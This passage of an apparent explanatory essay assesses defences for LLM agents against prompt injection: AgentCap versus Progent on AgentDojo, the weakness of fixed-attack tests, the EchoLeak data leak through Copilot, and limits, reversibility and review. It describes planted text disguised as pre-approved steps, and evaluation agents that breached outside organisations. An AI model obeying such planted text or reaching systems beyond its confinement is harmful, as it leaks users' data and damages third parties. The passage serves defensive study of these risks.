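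AgentCap also did better than Progent on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, it completed 78.35% of tasks without an attack and 74.88% under attack, compared with Progent's 68.04% and 59.64%. Attacks also succeeded less often against AgentCap with both models. Progent's rules often blocked legitimate calls because they limited arguments to values the model had expected. But the comparison partly reflects who wrote the rules, since Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies by hand from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, whereas the model under test wrote Progent's during the run. They fixed their policies before the evaluation, but an operator who can't foresee what users will ask for couldn't prepare as well.

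Each figure comes from a single run, so the variation between runs is unknown. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also report no tests with adaptive attacks. With GPT-5.4, AgentCap stopped every attack tested, but these were a fixed set written without knowledge of it. An attacker who knew the policy could look for an unprotected argument or an unlabeled field.

### Tests with an attacker who adapts

Tests with fixed attacks have misled researchers before. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve defenses that work on the model or its input, such as filters for suspicious text. Reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defenses, but rose above 90% for most of them when attackers adapted to the defense.

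AgentDojo's attacks may also have become too easy for current models to resist. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), every model tested resisted all 105 Slack attacks even with the policies off, so the test could reveal little about the defense. The paper therefore forced the agents that had read planted text to obey it, which is the right way to test a mechanism that should work whatever the model does.

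Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent against an adaptive attack using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The planted text presented the attacker's action as a routine step that someone had already approved. Ordinary attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it, and the adaptive attack succeeded in 2.6%. The disguise may have made the text less persuasive to the agent, so the lower rate is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks. The test comes from a security company that sells related tools, and nobody has peer-reviewed it.

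The paper didn't test an attack that stays entirely within the agent's authorised actions, but it proposes testing one next. Checks on tool calls should help least against such an attack.

### EchoLeak and two failed boundaries

*EchoLeak* (2025) describes how a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents, allowed data to leak through an approved channel. A stranger's email could cause Copilot to include private data in a web address in its answer. The user's program would then automatically fetch that address through a Microsoft domain on the list of approved destinations, sending the data to the attacker without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

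The list of approved domains worked as written, but it restricted only where requests could go, not what they contained. Labels might have helped if somebody had recognized that the answer itself was a channel for leaking data. By default, FIDES checks tool calls and treats answers to the user as harmless, although Costa and colleagues note that an operator can check answers too. Answers need that check when the program that displays them also acts on them.

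Two incidents in 2026 occurred because a boundary had failed or was missing. In July, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the research organisation METR reported in August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. In both cases, agents reached systems that the tests should have kept out of reach. Better confinement directly addresses such failures, whereas the 490-euro payment requires no breach.

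### Limiting the harm that remains

Confinement guarantees that an agent can use only the channels it has been given, whatever it does with them. Reducing the harm done through those channels requires information about the task, a way to undo mistakes, or a model that makes better choices.

Limits on amount and rate are the simplest addition. If the assistant can spend at most 2,000 euros a day and somebody compares the payments with the suppliers' statements each evening, at most 2,000 euros can be misspent before anyone notices. With a monthly comparison, the maximum is about 60,000 euros. A capability can enforce the daily limit, but the user has to decide how large a loss is tolerable, and payments within the limit can still be wrong.

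Some actions can be made reversible. The payment service could hold each payment until the evening, so that correcting 490 to 49 requires only an edit instead of a refund. Changes to files can also be undone if earlier versions are saved. But revealing a competitor's price to the stationer can't be undone.

Review helps most when the reviewer can consult a source that the agent can't influence. A person who reads only the assistant's summary may approve the 490 euros, since the summary will show the same amount. If a program matches payments to purchase orders, as described earlier, people can concentrate on the invoices that have no purchase order.

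Better training makes these safeguards necessary less often, because a model that reads decimals correctly and ignores planted orders will request fewer wrong payments. Even without AgentCap, fewer attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 than against GPT-4o. But training only changes how likely a bad choice is. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, in which attackers adapted their attempts. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63.0% after a hundred. A supplier who sends weekly invoices has about fifty chances a year to try an attack.
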